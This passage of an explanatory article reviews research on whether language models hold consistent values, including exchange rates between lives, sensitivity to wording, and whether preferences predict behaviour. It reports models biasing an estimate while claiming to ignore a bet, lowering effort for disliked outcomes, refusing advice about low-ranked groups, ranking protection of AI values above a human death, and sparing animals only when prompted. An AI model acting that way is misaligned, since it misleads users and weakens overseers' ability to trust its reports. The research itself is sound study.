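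A large exchange rate can also come from a slight preference if the model responds weakly to the number of lives. With slopes of 1, a rate of ten to one means that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. With slopes of 0.1, the same rate requires a gap of only 0.23, so the model picks the Japanese life just 59% of the time. It would also pick 20 lives over 10 only 53% of the time.

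### Why the curve doesn't add up welfare

Each doubling of the number of lives adds the same value, as each doubling of galaxies did for the agent that valued the logarithm of its galaxies. Going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from one million to two million, though the second step saves 100,000 times as many extra people. If each life contained the same welfare, total welfare would rise in proportion to N.

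The fit can't establish that the model values each life less when there are more of them. A model might always choose the option it estimates will save more people, but misjudge every number by a similar percentage. It would then pick two million over one million about as reliably as 20 over 10, and a fit that assumed equal variation at every number would give both pairs the same utility gap. A gamble could distinguish the two explanations. Given a choice between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 25, an agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved would take the gamble, which saves 13 on average, whereas an agent whose utility is ln(N) would take the certain ten, because their utility is 2.3 and the gamble's average utility is 1.6.

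The exchange rate is also a poor guide to how an agent would divide resources. Suppose it has 100 doses of a drug, each of which saves one life, and more than 100 patients in each country. If a Japanese life were always worth ten American ones, it would send every dose to Japan. If it instead maximises the sum of the two logarithmic curves, and their slopes are equal, it would send 50 doses to each country, because the constant b doesn't affect the split. With slopes of 0.8 for Japan and 1 for the United States, it would send 44 doses to Japan and 56 to the United States.

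The method ranks descriptions that give the number of people who survive and the group they belong to, but not how long they will live, whether they are in pain, or who depends on them. A blogger who applied the method to newer models found that Claude Haiku 4.5 placed "undocumented immigrants" highest among several immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. Both phrases refer to largely the same people, so their welfare can't explain the difference. The blogger also found that GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people a twentieth as much, while Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex.

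### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on wording by translating the questions into seven languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions within software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. However, the exchange rate between two outcomes could still change a lot even when the utilities across many outcomes are highly correlated.

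An online critic showed this with the researchers' own code. The original question had the model choose which state of the world it preferred, without making clear that choosing one group meant the other would die. When the critic added the deaths to each option, GPT-4o's exchange rates fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life.

The critic thought models might be treating the options as news. If you hear that doctors have saved an American from malaria, you also learn that an American had malaria, which is unusual and might mean an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer to hear about a Nigerian survivor without valuing Nigerians more. A co-author of the study replied that the experiment on lives avoids this problem because people die of terminal illness everywhere. That is a fair answer to the malaria example, but it doesn't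 explain why spelling out the deaths changed the rates so much. The same co-author reported that letting models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to one.

The critic's own figure for the original question was 6.2, already lower than the published ten. The finding about GPT-4o's wellbeing also has a wording problem. In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years for "you" more than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", so it may not always have taken "you" to mean an AI.

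In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices depend on the task they are doing. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model could reason before it chose. The broad order of the outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers weren't surprised, because Mazeika and colleagues had reported that different models agree on broad comparisons, ranking saving lives above receiving money, and money above debt. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated debts more highly when it was writing a Reddit post.

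Finer comparisons were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. This ratio describes the same kind of trade-off as a number of lives would. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

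These shifts may not mean that the model's values changed. Someone writing a script for a video blogger has to guess what the blogger would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate such guesses from the model's own preferences. Either way, a rate measured in one context poorly predicts the rate in another. Answers to general questions about values may be especially sensitive to wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording a standard values questionnaire made models' scores vary by 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for decisions in described scenarios.

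### Allowing models to have no preference

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't rate two lives as equally valuable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between pairs of countries from the original study. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

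Mazeika and colleagues argue that their method already detects indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into 50%, as it should for an indifferent model. Averaging also made the utilities fit better across many models.

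This answers part of the objection, since a model with no leaning would have an exchange rate of one. It doesn't show that a leaning counts as a value if it appears only when the model is forced to choose. But the neutral answers in Khan and colleagues' experiment don't prove that GPT-4o is impartial either. Developers train models to avoid offensive statements, so a model may answer neutrally despite having a leaning, just as a prejudiced person may tick "no preference" on a form.

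One test of a model's answers is whether they predict its other choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When they allowed "equal" or "depends" in the direct comparisons, models gave those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The remaining answers predicted the dilemma choices better. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the values it endorsed and the values its forced choices favoured rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

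Some models therefore seem to have a few firm priorities and many weak ones. Forcing a model to answer mixes the two, so the fitted utilities may look like a complete ranking when the model has only a partial one.

### Whether the rankings guide behaviour

An exchange rate between lives would matter most if it affected a model's behaviour when nobody was asking about lives. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities, then tested the models in separate conversations. The rankings predicted which of two entities a model would advise a user to donate to, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

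The rankings were much worse at predicting how well models worked. When a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly win money for one of the entities, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on complex, multi-step tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their effort. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of this work, reports that several of the disturbing preferences reappeared, including valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims above Christians.

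The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If the model won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of its own ranking. A panel of other models compared the two versions without knowing the prizes:

| What the researchers compared | How often the panel preferred the first version |
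|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The models did better work when told to, but not when offered a prize they ranked highly. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason first made a consistent difference. A commenter suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that harmful prizes in the same format did lower the quality of the work, and that the models rarely expressed this suspicion in their written reasoning.

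Their result is strong evidence against treating the utilities as rewards that models strive for, but weaker evidence that models have no values. A surgeon who prefers one charity to another doesn't operate less carefully when the fee goes to the one she likes less. Similarly, a model trained to help everyone equally well might have a real ranking that doesn't affect its work.

Models' values do sometimes affect their work, however. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to accurately estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one case where the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million,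 Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure down to 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

The two sets of results are compatible. The giraffe bet set a good cause against a bad one, and Zhou and Ackerman also found an effect when a prize was clearly harmful. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for the much finer distinction between an American life and a Japanese one. Betley and colleagues also caution that many of the biases were small and that their experiments did not include real tasks with high stakes.

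Other experiments test the trade-offs models make while pursuing a goal. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to one-off questions with moves in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than the moves did. In a simulated maize harvest, nine language models each directed two tractors and could either drive over an animal in the way or spend fuel to avoid it. Whether they spared the animals depended heavily on a few sentences in the instructions. When the instructions mentioned morality, five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals. With neutral instructions, all six killed more than 84%.

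### A value system or a by-product of the questions

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. On this view, training gives a model a general way of evaluating outcomes, which it uses whenever it has to choose. That would explain why thousands of separate answers fit one scale, and why a ranking measured in one conversation predicts donation advice in another. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from about 150,000 queries to models. It finds a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, although their answers to the same question can vary between opposing views.

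Alternatively, models may absorb many loose associations from human writing, and the wording of a forced choice may determine which ones affect the answer. A statistical fit would then turn the answers into numbers that look precise. This would explain why "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" get such different values. Consistent answers alone can't rule out this explanation, because associations learned from the same text can also be consistent.

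The evidence favours the first explanation for broad priorities, such as putting lives above money, and the second for the exchange rates between lives of different nationalities. Both explanations could apply to the same model.

Researchers could test the exchange rates directly by having a model manage ambulances for two cities as part of a long task, swapping only the names of the countries, and checking whether the ambulances move in the direction that the model's fitted curves predict. They would need to publish the prediction first, give the model the option of treating the cities equally, and repeat the test with different instructions.

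Researchers could also change the supposed utilities and observe the effects. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. A stricter test would alter the activations that the probe reads, without retraining the model, and then have the model allocate the ambulances. If both its "A" or "B" answers and its allocation changed as predicted, the probe would be reading something the model uses to make decisions. If only the answers changed, the probe would be reading something that matters mainly for answering questionnaires.
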